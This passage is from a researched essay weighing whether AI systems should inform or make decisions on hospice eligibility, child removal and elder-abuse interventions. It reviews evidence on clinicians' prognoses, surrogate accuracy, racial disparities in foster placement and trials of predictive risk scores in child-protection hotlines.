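# Should AI Decide End-of-Life Care, Child Removal and Elder-Abuse Cases?

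## What are these decisions, and who makes them now?

In end-of-life care, child protection and adult protection, people make grave decisions about someone else's life, often quickly and on incomplete information. Doctors and relatives decide whether a dying patient should move to hospice or come off life support. Judges decide whether a child should be removed from home, relying largely on information from a state agency. Caseworkers decide whether the state should step in when an older person appears to be suffering abuse, which can include judging whether the person is still capable of refusing their help. The rules differ between countries and, in the United States, mostly between states. Hospice is the exception, because Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, applies one rule nationwide.

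Software already helps staff with parts of this work. The disputed proposal is to let an AI system make some of these decisions itself. People who argue about it often fail to distinguish between informing a decision, making it, and answering for it afterwards to a family or a court. Medicine has had little practical need to separate these roles because one doctor may perform all three for a patient. An AI system could take over informing or making the decision, leaving no obvious person to answer for it.

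### Hospice and the withdrawal of treatment

Hospice care aims to keep people near death comfortable rather than cure them. Nurses, aides and social workers visit, usually at the patient's home, and Medicare pays the hospice a daily rate whether or not anyone visits that day. The patient gives up Medicare coverage of other treatment for the terminal illness, but can leave hospice at any time and get that coverage back. Of the Medicare patients who died in 2024, 52.9 percent had used hospice, according to *Hospice services* (2026), a chapter in the yearly report of MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

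A patient who wants hospice also has to qualify. A hospice physician and the patient's attending physician, if there is one, must certify that they expect the patient to live no more than six months if the illness takes its usual course. The certification lasts up to 90 days. The hospice physician alone can then renew it for another 90 days, and after that for 60 days at a time without limit. A patient who lives longer than six months can stay in hospice as long as the physician keeps certifying the same prognosis.

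Under the federal regulation *Certification of terminal illness* (eCFR), the certificate rests on a physician's clinical judgment of the patient's prognosis. The physician who signs it must include a short narrative of the clinical findings, which "cannot contain check boxes or standard language used for all patients", and must attest to having composed it. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants cannot certify, according to CGS Medicare's *Hospice Certification / Recertification Requirements*.

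That doctor sometimes has a financial interest in the prognosis. The Congressional Research Service says the prognosis may involve professional judgment rather than objective diagnostic criteria, and lists this among the features that make the benefit vulnerable to fraud. Long stays are more profitable because patients need the most visits at the beginning and end of a stay. MedPAC found that stays averaged 120 days at for-profit hospices and 71 at nonprofits. For-profit hospices admit more patients with slow diseases such as dementia, which explains some of the gap, but their stays were longer for every type of diagnosis.

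Most patients still enter hospice late. The median stay among patients who died in 2024 was 19 days. A quarter stayed five days or fewer, while one in ten stayed 291 or more, which pulls the average up to 99.6 days. More than a quarter enrolled only in the last week of life, which is commonly thought too late for patients and families to benefit fully. MedPAC attributes late enrollment to sudden declines, doctors who put off the conversation, families who want to exhaust every treatment, and the rule that patients must give up other treatment to enroll.

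Other patients leave hospice alive. They made up 19.1 percent of all hospice discharges in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Hospice Monitoring Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Some had changed their minds, moved away or switched hospices, but 88,851 were recorded as no longer terminally ill. Clark (2026), in *My Husband Was Kicked Out of Hospice for Dying Too Slowly*, says about 1 in 16 patients lose eligibility this way. The federal count is consistent with that share for stays that ended during the year, but it is nearer 1 in 22 of everyone enrolled at any point in the year. Clark's husband was 73 when doctors told him in January 2026 that an aneurysm or sepsis would probably kill him, and one guessed it would happen within weeks. By May he had improved so much that the hospice discharged him.

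Withdrawing life support is a separate act that usually happens in a hospital. The team turns off a ventilator, or stops dialysis or the drugs that hold up a patient's blood pressure, and treats any distress that follows. The patient decides if she has decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate this particular choice. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, a bioethicist interviewed in Harvard Medical School's *Should AI Be Used in End-Of-Life Medical Decisions?*, treats it as the ordinary rule of medicine that doctors do what a competent patient wants unless it is medically contraindicated. A patient can have capacity for one choice but not another. Someone with moderate dementia may be able to say which daughter should speak for her but unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery.

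Many patients near death have lost the capacity to make medical decisions. Doctors then look for an advance directive, a document in which the patient, while still capable, listed treatments to refuse or named someone to decide. If the patient named no one, most states supply a surrogate from a ranked list of relatives, typically starting with the spouse and then the adult children. The surrogate should first try substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. If nobody knows enough about the patient for that, the surrogate uses the best interests standard, which means choosing what would be best for the patient, regardless of what the patient wanted. The two standards can conflict. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness had always refused blood, a surrogate using substituted judgment would refuse a transfusion that a surrogate considering only medical benefit would accept.

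Even good evidence of past wishes can mislead, because a directive written in good health is partly a guess about what the person will want once ill. Brendel notes that people who swear they could never live with a given disability often change their minds, and that some report a better quality of life a year after a severe spinal injury than before it.

Joan, an invented patient, is 82, with dementia and a failing heart, and has been in the hospital three times since spring. She can no longer follow an explanation of her treatment, and she left no advance directive. Her cardiologist thinks she may well die within six months but has been wrong about her before. Her daughter Carol wants hospice now, because she remembers Joan saying at her own husband's bedside that nobody was ever to keep her going like that. Her daughter Denise, who lives with Joan, says her mother still enjoys most days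 and should get hospital treatment, including a ventilator if she needs one. The state's list of who can decide for a patient ranks the daughters equally. If they can't agree, the hospital can call in its ethics committee, and either daughter can go to court.

### Taking a child from home

A child protection case normally begins with a report, often from a teacher, doctor or police officer who is legally required to make one. Hotline staff then screen the report to decide whether anyone will investigate. According to the Child Welfare Information Gateway, they screen a report in when it contains enough information to suggest that an investigation is warranted, and may screen it out when it contains too little to follow up or describes something outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect.

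A caseworker then visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. Some states use "alternative response" for lower-risk families, in which the caseworker offers services and makes no finding about abuse. If the agency believes a child cannot safely stay at home, it goes to court. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *How the Child Welfare System Works*, the judge can issue temporary orders, including shelter care for the child, and at a later hearing takes evidence and decides whether maltreatment occurred. In an emergency, the child may enter foster care before a judge reviews the case. A judge who finds the home unsafe orders or continues a placement elsewhere, along with family visits and services that the parents must complete, according to the Center for Justice Innovation (2022). The judge may speak with the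 child or appoint a lawyer for the child.

Fewer child welfare cases remain at each stage. Child Welfare Monitor, a blog whose author worries that agencies now intervene too little, reports the federal figures for 2024 in *Child Maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. They concluded that 532,228 children were victims. That year, 170,943 children entered foster care, according to the Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*, whose count leaves out Washington and Wyoming.

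"Victim" here means a child whom a state has found to have been abused or neglected, and states differ widely in how they make that finding. New Jersey recorded 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4. Child Welfare Monitor is surely right that abuse is not more than ten times as common in Maine as in New Jersey. Texas has narrowed its definition of neglect, and New York now requires stronger evidence before a caseworker can confirm a report. Both changes can lower the number of recorded victims even if parents behave no differently.

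Children are removed more often for neglect than for violence. Neglect was a circumstance in 55 percent of the 2024 entries into care, a caretaker's drug use in 31 percent and physical abuse in 13 percent, with some children counted under more than one heading. Removal is usually meant to be temporary. The plan at entry was reunification for 69 percent of the children, but only 45 percent of those who left care that year went back to their families.

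Danny, who is also invented, is four. Agency staff have received five reports about him in two years, all for neglect: he was alone in the apartment one evening, there was no food in the kitchen, he missed clinic appointments. They screened out three, and a caseworker investigated the fourth but could not confirm it. The fifth has just come in from his preschool. His mother, Tess, is addicted to opioids and has twice started treatment and stopped. She plainly loves him, and he runs to her at the end of the day. Nobody has seen a bruise. Cases like this are not rare. NCSACW, a federally funded center on substance abuse and child welfare, counted 35,709 children under six who entered care in the 2025 fiscal year with a parent's alcohol or drug abuse on record.

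### Stepping in for an older adult

Adult protective services are the state and county agencies that respond to suspected abuse, neglect and financial exploitation of older people and of younger adults with disabilities. Many of their cases involve self-neglect, where no one else is causing the harm. The early steps resemble those in child protection. Staff screen a report, then a caseworker visits and decides whether the evidence supports it. The caseworker can then offer help, such as home care, a move, a new arrangement for paying bills, or a referral to the police.

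Elder-abuse cases differ from child-removal cases in how much a refusal counts. A court can remove a child over a parent's objection, but an adult with capacity can generally refuse services, even ones almost anyone else would accept, and can go on living with the person who is harming him. The police may still pursue a crime. To protect the adult against his will, the agency ordinarily has to persuade a court that he lacks capacity. The court may then appoint a guardian to make some or all of his decisions. Guardianship can take away a person's control over his money, his medical care and where he lives, so courts are generally supposed to prefer any less drastic measure that would work.

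Much therefore depends on whether the person has the capacity to decide, which is hard for a caseworker to judge. A person may refuse help because of fear, dependence on the abuser, a settled preference, or early dementia that impairs their arithmetic but not their conversation.

Walter is an invented 84-year-old who lives alone. His nephew Greg does the shopping and carries Walter's bank card. Greg has withdrawn about $30,000 over eight months, and a bank teller reported it. Walter tells the caseworker roughly how much money is in the account and who has been taking it. He says that Greg is the only person who visits, that the money is his to lose, and that he would like her to leave. He is thinner than he was last year, and he gets the month wrong.

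### What a machine could take over

"Using AI" in any of these cases could mean one of four arrangements, each giving the system more control than the last. The system could inform the person who decides, recommend an action, set a default that takes effect unless a person overrides it, or make the decision itself.

| Step | Joan | Danny | Walter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Her doctor sees an estimate of her chance of dying within six months | Hotline staff see a risk score beside the new report | The caseworker sees that a bank's model has flagged the withdrawals |
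| Recommends | Software advises the doctor to certify her for hospice | Software advises staff to investigate | Software advises the caseworker to seek a capacity assessment |
| Sets a default | A hospice referral goes out in two days unless the doctor cancels it | An investigation opens unless a supervisor stops it | The bank blocks the card unless the caseworker objects |
| Decides | The output settles whether she qualifies | The output opens or closes the case | The output settles whether the card stays blocked |

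The two lower steps are decision support, because the person receives a score, a summary or advice but still has to decide. The top step is delegation, in which an AI system's output settles the matter and no person decides the case afresh. Defaults are harder to classify. A supervisor who reads Danny's file and lets the investigation go ahead has made a decision, but if she lets forty such defaults through unread, she has delegated them, even if her job is officially to decide them.

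Each of these cases also contains several smaller decisions, and AI might have a different role in each. Whether Joan will die within six months is a forecast. Whether she would have wanted hospice is a question about her, and which daughter should speak for her is partly a question of law. Software could take over the forecast completely and have no role in the other two. A person who opposes "AI deciding about hospice" may not object to that, or may object strongly because everything else depends on the forecast.

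The kind of system also matters. A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely an event is. Its designers must choose an event that the records contain, such as a death or a placement in foster care. The hotline score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the best-known example in child protection. The model gives similar numbers to people with similar records, and researchers can later compare its estimates with what happened. But it can't account for Tess restarting treatment unless somebody has entered that as data. An agency's recorded actions are also an imperfect measure of what happened to a child.

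A language model, an AI system trained on text, can work directly from the notes. It could read Danny's whole file, draft the caseworker's assessment, and argue for removing him or, given a different prompt, for leaving him where he is. This is much closer to what doctors and caseworkers do, but it is harder to check because a persuasive argument doesn't come with an error rate. Language models also make the steps of the ladder harder to tell apart. A doctor might ask only for a summary of Joan's chart, which is the bottom step, but a summary that leaves out her good months amounts to a recommendation.

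Existing law already blocks some of the higher levels of automation. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the United States, courts, not agencies, order a child's placement in foster care when a parent objects. The hospice rule affects lower levels of automation than either of these. A physician who signs a narrative written by a language model has still made the decision, at least formally, but cannot truthfully attest to having composed the narrative.

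## How well do people make these decisions, and what follows for machines?

The case for letting an AI system decide begins with how often people get these decisions wrong. Researchers have found reasons to worry about how accurately doctors forecast death, how well relatives guess what a patient would have wanted, and how consistently child protection staff treat similar families.

### Doctors' forecasts

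Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had referred patients to five Chicago hospice programs over 130 days in 1996. They asked for each doctor's best guess of how long the patient had left, which could differ from what the doctor had told the family. They got usable forecasts from 343 doctors for 468 patients, half of whom died within 24 days. They counted a forecast as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as the doctor expected. Twenty percent of forecasts were accurate, 63 percent were too optimistic and 17 percent were too pessimistic. Predicted survival averaged 5.3 times actual survival.

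The last figure overstates the usual error, because a few extreme forecasts can pull up an average of ratios. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) gives the medians from the same study as 77 days predicted and 24 days lived, a ratio of about three. Across 17 studies and 4,511 forecasts in the review, median predicted survival ranged from 86 days below median actual survival to 93 days above it, though most groups of clinicians overestimated.

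The longer the Chicago doctors had known a patient, the more likely their forecast was to be wrong. Christakis and Lamont suspect that personal investment makes forecasts less accurate. Julia Smith, a hospice medical director who wrote a commentary on the study, recalled not asking a woman with breast cancer about resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten her. That night the woman went into shock and ended up in intensive care with a breathing tube.

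More recent figures look better. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) covers forecasts by about 430 doctors and 780 nurses for 1,833 people with incurable cancer in England and Wales. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse agreed on a forecast that death was days, weeks, or at least two months away. These forecasts were right 61.9 percent of the time, while always answering "at least two months" would have been right 45 percent of the time. When doctors expected death within a week, they were right 77 percent of the time, but they expected it for only 37 percent of the patients who did die that soon.

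Part of the contrast with Chicago comes from the scoring. A doctor who gives a patient four days fails the Chicago test if the patient lives for two. One objection, in a commentary published by CancerNetwork, is that a family may not see much difference. The hospice rule is also less strict than the test. A doctor will certify the patient whether the estimate is 77 days or 24, since both are far below six months. The harm occurs earlier, when a doctor who thinks there is plenty of time doesn't raise hospice at all, and those cases are missing from a study of patients already in hospice. These figures are also hard to apply to Joan, because two thirds of the Chicago patients and everyone in the British study had cancer, and Smith notes that other diseases give doctors fewer clear turning points.

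### Relatives' guesses, and what guessing costs them

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. For a choice between accepting and refusing a treatment, random guessing would be right half the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned as next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. Even if Joan had named Carol or Denise years ago, these results give no reason to think that daughter would now predict her wishes better.

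The task also hurts many of the people who do it. *Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) covers 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, most of whom had made end-of-life decisions. In the studies that counted how many surrogates were affected, at least a third experienced a negative emotional burden, commonly stress, guilt, or doubt about whether they had chosen rightly. It typically lasted months and sometimes years. A few surrogates also reported satisfaction at having supported the patient. Wendler and Rid warn that some studies could not separate the effect of deciding from the effect of grief.

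Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, measured regret about the decision itself. Six months after a relative's stay in one of five Pittsburgh intensive care units, 19 percent of 748 surrogates had moderate to strong regret about decisions on life support, 54 percent had mild regret and 27 percent had none. Regret was higher when the patient had died or was severely disabled. Surrogates may therefore regret a sound decision that turned out badly, so regret is a poor measure of error. Regret is still a harm of the present system, and supporters of delegation can fairly ask why a daughter should have to bear it if her guess is only moderately reliable.

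### Unequal treatment of similar children

The most direct way to test caseworkers' consistency is to give several of them the same file. Michigan comes close to this by accident because it assigns hotline calls and investigations almost at random. Each worker gets a similar mix of families, so when one removes children more often than another, the difference is mostly due to the workers.

Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, used this to compare how staff treated Black and white children in more than 200,000 allegations between 2008 and 2019. They wanted to compare children who faced the same danger at home, but nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was taken away. To estimate this, they looked at workers who removed almost no children. Nearly all the children assigned to such a worker stayed home, so what happened to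 them approximates what would have happened to all the children if none had been removed. They measured danger by whether a child left at home would be the subject of another maltreatment investigation within six months.

Among children with the same measured danger, calls about Black children ended in foster care 55 percent more often than calls about white children. The gap was 1.1 percentage points, which implies about 3 placements per 100 calls for Black children and 2 for white children. Hotline screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of the gap and investigators for the rest, even though investigators see nearly everything the screeners saw and have weeks to consider it.

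Almost all of the gap was among children in danger. Staff placed 8.5 percent of these Black children and 4.5 percent of these white children in foster care, while the difference among children not in danger was small and statistically insignificant. Baron and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the system fails white children by leaving them in dangerous homes. Earlier research in Michigan had found that at-risk children of both races did better in foster care. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern nationally, and the disparity was five times larger among children in danger than among the others. The national disparity shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer Black children who were in danger, which may have left more of them exposed to harm.

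Allegheny County's practice before it introduced its risk score helps explain how such differences arise. Screeners could look up a family's history with the courts, clinics and shelters, but the county had no way to ensure that they used it consistently, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). A father's recent arrest might count toward investigating one child and be ignored for another. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) add in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that screeners never learned what happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve. In those years, screeners sent calls about Black children for investigation 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more often than calls about white children with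 the same potential for later maltreatment.

### The argument from accuracy

Supporters of delegation can turn this record into a short argument:

1. People make grave errors in these decisions.
2. An AI system would make fewer.
3. No other consideration outweighs that difference.
4. So the AI system should decide.

In 2017 Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, academics at Auckland and Berkeley, defended a similar view in an ethical review of the Allegheny score. They judged the county's use of the score ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations, and argued that declining to use the most accurate measure of risk also raises serious ethical problems. A hotline has to sort families somehow. If it sorts them less accurately than it could, more children stay in danger or more families face needless investigations, and often both.

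This shifts the burden of proof, since a county that rejects a better tool has also made a choice that can harm people. But Dare and Gambrill were defending a score that a screener reads before deciding, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it never intended the tool to replace human decisions. Their argument supports premise 2 for one kind of forecast, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. They were also involved in the project, as the county lists both among the consortium that won the contract to develop the tool.

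The general evidence for premise 2 is much older. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained clinicians with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as who would fail a training course or break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues did a similar review in 2000, covering 136 studies from medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and clinicians did clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. The usual explanation is that a formula gives the same weight to the same fact every time, whereas a tired clinician may not.

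Those studies compared how well formulas and people predict an outcome that both sides agree on and that someone later records. They did not test whether formulas or people make better decisions once they have a prediction. A formula could predict Joan's death more accurately than her cardiologist could and still give no information about whether she would accept a ventilator for two more months at home with Denise.

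### When nobody can check the answer

Premise 1 assumes that we can recognize an error. We can eventually recognize one in a survival forecast by comparing the forecast with the date of the patient's death.

A surrogate's decision is much harder to check. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why. The patient may have left no record of her wishes, and nobody can ask her now, or later if the team withdraws treatment and she dies. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her answer. The 68 percent figure avoids this problem because it comes from people who could still speak for themselves and were asked about illnesses they didn't have. Earp and colleagues accept this as the best available method, and argue that researchers should compare relatives and software on the same imagined cases. That would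 show which is better at predicting answers to a questionnaire. It would be weaker evidence of which is better at predicting what patients want once they are ill, because people often change their minds by then.

It is hard to tell whether a child-protection decision was right, because if a judge removes Danny, nobody will ever learn whether Tess would have kept him safe. Baron and colleagues' method recovers averages across thousands of children but can't identify which removals were mistaken. Their stand-in for danger is another investigation within six months, which depends on someone making a report and a screener accepting it, and which may find nothing. Staff left at home more than 90 percent of the children who met that measure, and hardly anyone would call all of those decisions errors. The measure works well for comparing two groups of children, but much less well for defining who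 should have been removed.

Suppose Walter's caseworker respects his refusal and Greg takes another $20,000. If Walter had the capacity to decide, she was right to leave him alone, even though he lost the money. A system that learned from financial losses would record her decision as a failure.

Despite this, Premise 1 still holds in a narrower form, because some faults can be detected without knowing the correct decision. If two investigators would treat the same family differently, the family's future depends on who was on duty. If staff treat Black and white children differently at the same level of danger, something has gone wrong even if nobody can say which group they are treating correctly. The strongest evidence about human decisions in favor of delegation is of this kind. It shows that people are inconsistent, and formulas are good at being consistent. But a formula can also be consistently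 wrong, making the same mistake about every family with the same record.

### Would a system make fewer errors?

For predicting death, the evidence favors formulas over clinicians less clearly than Meehl's tradition would suggest. Colin Murray Parkes, a psychiatrist who also commented on the Chicago study, told doctors to stop guessing and use two short scoring systems, the Palliative Prognostic Index and the Palliative Prognostic score. Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, later tested both systems and two others on the 1,833 British patients. None beat the clinicians. The Index was significantly worse than the clinicians at identifying who would live three or six weeks. The score did about as well as the clinicians, but one of its six inputs is the clinician's own forecast.

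These are simple bedside tools, and a model trained on complete medical records might do better. Most of the clinicians were also palliative care specialists, who may forecast better than the general doctors who make many hospice referrals. Premise 2 still needs separate evidence for each task. For predicting patients' wishes, Earp and colleagues cite an early preference predictor that was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as relatives are.

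Meehl's formulas always gave the same answer for the same facts, while Earp and colleagues concede that a language model's answer can change with the wording of the request. Today's models are far more capable than any formula in those studies and may well prove more accurate than people. But anyone who cites the older results to defend using language models has to show that the models are also consistent.

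An average can also hide poor performance on hard cases. Suppose a county gets 100 hotline reports, of which 80 are easy and 20 are like Danny's, and someone knows the right answer to each. A system gets 76 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones right, or 86 in all. A supervisor gets 70 and 12, or 82. The system is more accurate overall but worse on the reports that most needed judgment, so the county would do better to let it handle only the easy ones. But the system could just as well be the better one on hard reports. The Chicago doctors who knew their patients best were most often wrong, although people like to think their judgment is most valuable in hard cases. Meehl himself allowed that a person should overrule a formula on learning a decisive fact it lacks, such as that someone predicted to go to the movies has broken a leg. If Tess restarted treatment yesterday, that might be such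 a fact or it might be the third false start, and a county can't tell which from an overall accuracy rate.

A system can also inherit faults from earlier stages, since a model that advises investigators is used only on the families whom call screeners referred. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues considered using algorithmic recommendations to remove the racial disparity in placements, and found that earlier discrimination by screeners affects the results of such policies.

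### Which people should the machine have to beat?

Most of these studies measured people working under poor conditions. The Chicago doctors gave a forecast over the phone, and Allegheny's screeners got no feedback. A system that does better than they did might not do better than people working under better conditions.

Some improvements look easy to make. Christakis and Lamont recommend a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is not attached to the patient, since the most experienced quarter of the doctors they studied were the most accurate. Asking for a range instead of a single number may also help. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues asked cancer specialists for a worst case, a middle case and a best case for each of 102 patients, and the ranges matched the patients' actual survival well. Counties could also tell screeners what happened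 to the families they screened out.

Other kinds of support have shown little benefit. Talking about treatment in advance did not make surrogates more accurate, and a nurse-led support program made no significant difference to regret among the Pittsburgh families. A review by Bibas and colleagues, described in *Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit*, covered 13 randomized trials of help for surrogates, including ethics and palliative care consultations. The review found no consistent improvement in depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or satisfaction with care.

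"Blind removals", in which agencies try to take race out of the removal decision, may target the wrong stage. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, found that in most foster care systems Black children are overrepresented because agencies investigate their families far more often, and that after an investigation staff remove Black and white children at similar rates. This seems to conflict with the Michigan finding that investigators cause most of the disparity. Both can be true if the investigated Black children were on average in less danger than the investigated white children, because equal removal rates would then be unequal treatment. Either way, giving the people who make these decisions better support may not close the gap.

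The most important comparison for delegation is between the system alone and a person who sees its output. If a doctor who sees a good forecast does as well as the forecast alone, accuracy gives no reason to remove the doctor. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial disparities in screening narrowed after Allegheny introduced its score, while supervisors still made the final decision. The argument for delegation therefore depends on people who see the output overriding it badly often enough to lose much of the gain. That may be true of some decisions, and it can be tested.

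More data of this kind won't settle premise 3. Suppose a system were right about patients like Joan nine times in ten, and her cardiologist were right seven times in ten. Carol and Denise might still want the decision to come from someone who has met their mother and has to face them afterwards. A supporter of delegation can answer that granting families this wish would mean two more patients in every ten got the wrong care.

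## Have risk scores made child protection better?

Of the three areas, child protection has the best evidence on what happens when decision-makers can see a machine's forecast. Several American counties use a predictive risk model when a report reaches the hotline, and researchers have compared what happened to children with and without it. The evidence covers only the decision whether to investigate a report. These tools aren't used to order a child's removal, which still requires a caseworker's visit and, if the parents object, a judge's decision.

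### How the Allegheny score works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology won the contract to build it. The team also included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California.

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report that meets the state's legal definition of abuse. The tool affects only the other reports, which screeners can choose whether to investigate. These mostly allege neglect and made up 85 percent of the reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

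A screener first reads the allegation and looks up the family's history, then runs the tool. The tool draws on the county's linked records for everyone named in the report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. The records cover earlier child protection reports, the courts, the jail, other county services and the child's birth. Race is not an input. For each child, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It converts that chance into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

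Risk rises unevenly with the score, which is not a percentage. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a similar tool that a Colorado county tested. A score of 1 on that tool meant less than a 0.5 percent chance of removal within two years, 15 meant 14 percent, and 20, the top score, meant 48 percent. Given one child whom the authorities later removed and one whom they did not, the Colorado model would score the removed child higher about 76 percent of the time. The figure was 72 percent for Allegheny's model and would be 50 percent for random guessing.

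Allegheny's software also sets a default for the highest and lowest scores. If the highest score is above 17 and the household has a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves screening the report out. A low-risk notice recommends screening the report out, but the screener can ignore it without asking anyone. The county has changed the low-risk rule over time, and from October 2019 it applied only when the highest score was 12 or less and no child was aged six or younger. When neither notice applies, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

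Suppose Danny and Tess live in Pittsburgh. The preschool's report alleges neglect, so the screener has a choice about whether to investigate. The software finds four earlier reports in two years, along with whatever the courts, the jail and county services have recorded about Tess. Her two attempts at treatment may appear if a county program was involved, but probably won't if she went to a private clinic. If the score is 19, an investigation opens unless a supervisor agrees to stop it. If it is 14, the screener sees the score and decides. She also decides if it is 6, because Danny is four, which is too young for the low-risk default. If there is an investigation, the caseworker who visits Tess won't know the score.

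Staff thought three of Danny's earlier reports were not worth investigating, but those reports are still part of the history the model uses to estimate his risk.

### Three studies of what changed

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared Allegheny's decisions before and after 2016. Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in the Colorado county. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomized trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania.

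| | Allegheny | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reports about Black and white children, before and after the tool | Families assigned at random to have a score shown or hidden | Supervisors given a score or not, at random |
| Size | 79,725 reports over almost ten years | 4,681 children on 2,832 reports over 17 months | 4,752 child referrals over 14 months |
| Who used the score | Hotline screeners and their supervisors | Teams of about five workers | Supervisors |
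| What the researchers measured | Racial gaps in investigation and removal | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Foster care, services and later reports |

Before Allegheny adopted the tool, staff investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children, by 10.9 percentage points. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. Among families with the same score and similar allegations, it shrank by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap shrank most at scores of 18 to 20, where the high-risk default usually applies, so the default probably caused much of the reduction. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the reduction at the highest scores lasted.

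The racial gap in removals within three months of a report also fell by about half, or 1.7 to 1.9 points depending on the method. The investigators and judges who decided on those removals did not use the score, so the change must have come from which families the county investigated. The evidence for this drop is a little weaker, because the 1.7-point estimate, which uses the reports that Pennsylvania always investigates as a comparison group, is statistically significant only by a loose standard.

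The racial gap could have shrunk because staff overlooked Black children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted apparent misses, meaning screened-out reports involving a child who entered foster care within six months. These fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no maltreatment fell by 18 percent for both groups. By these measures, staff made better decisions for both groups, and part of the racial gap probably closed because they investigated more high-risk white families.

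The weakness of this evidence is that it measures outcomes by the agency's own actions. The model predicts removal, and the researchers also use removal to identify misses. If the county removes the wrong children, both the model and the researchers' test of it will repeat the mistake. Something else may also have changed around 2016, although the researchers saw no consistent trend in the gap beforehand. Stanford researchers reported more mixed results in an evaluation that the county published, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). They found that accuracy may have decreased slightly on one measure. Rittenhouse and colleagues read the same evaluation as suggesting that staff got better at choosing whom to investigate, especially among white children.

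Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across Colorado, so they did not have to rely on the agency's assessment of its own work. Teams of workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. After they heard the allegation, someone looked up the family in the software, which showed scores for some families and hid them for others. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group. Workers did not have to use the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

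Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 7 percent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit, all of which fell, into one index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which passes the threshold (p = 0.046), but they had not specified before the trial how they would combine the six. Visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment, the most direct measure, fell by 16 percent, but there were too few to rule out chance.

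The results suggest that the tool improved children's safety, but one trial with p-values this close to the significance threshold isn't conclusive. The tool was also cheap, at about $280,000 over two years.

The improvement came from choosing different families to investigate. Surprisingly, workers did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they screened out had less harm in later hospital records than those screened out by teams without a score. Among the children they did investigate, caseworkers found an existing injury in about 11 percent, up from 6 percent. In their notes, they mentioned siblings and custody more often and, for families with a history, used more words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, workers no longer had to piece together the family's past and had more time to think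 about what had changed.

Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". Danny's report would be one of them. A high score would only confirm what the screener can see from his four earlier reports. The team needs to know whether this week is different, and has to judge that from the preschool's account.

The Colorado trial is much less informative about race, because it included only 170 Black children. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and teams with it did not. But some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in health gaps between groups of children. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software error and now say they can't distinguish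 the reduction from zero.

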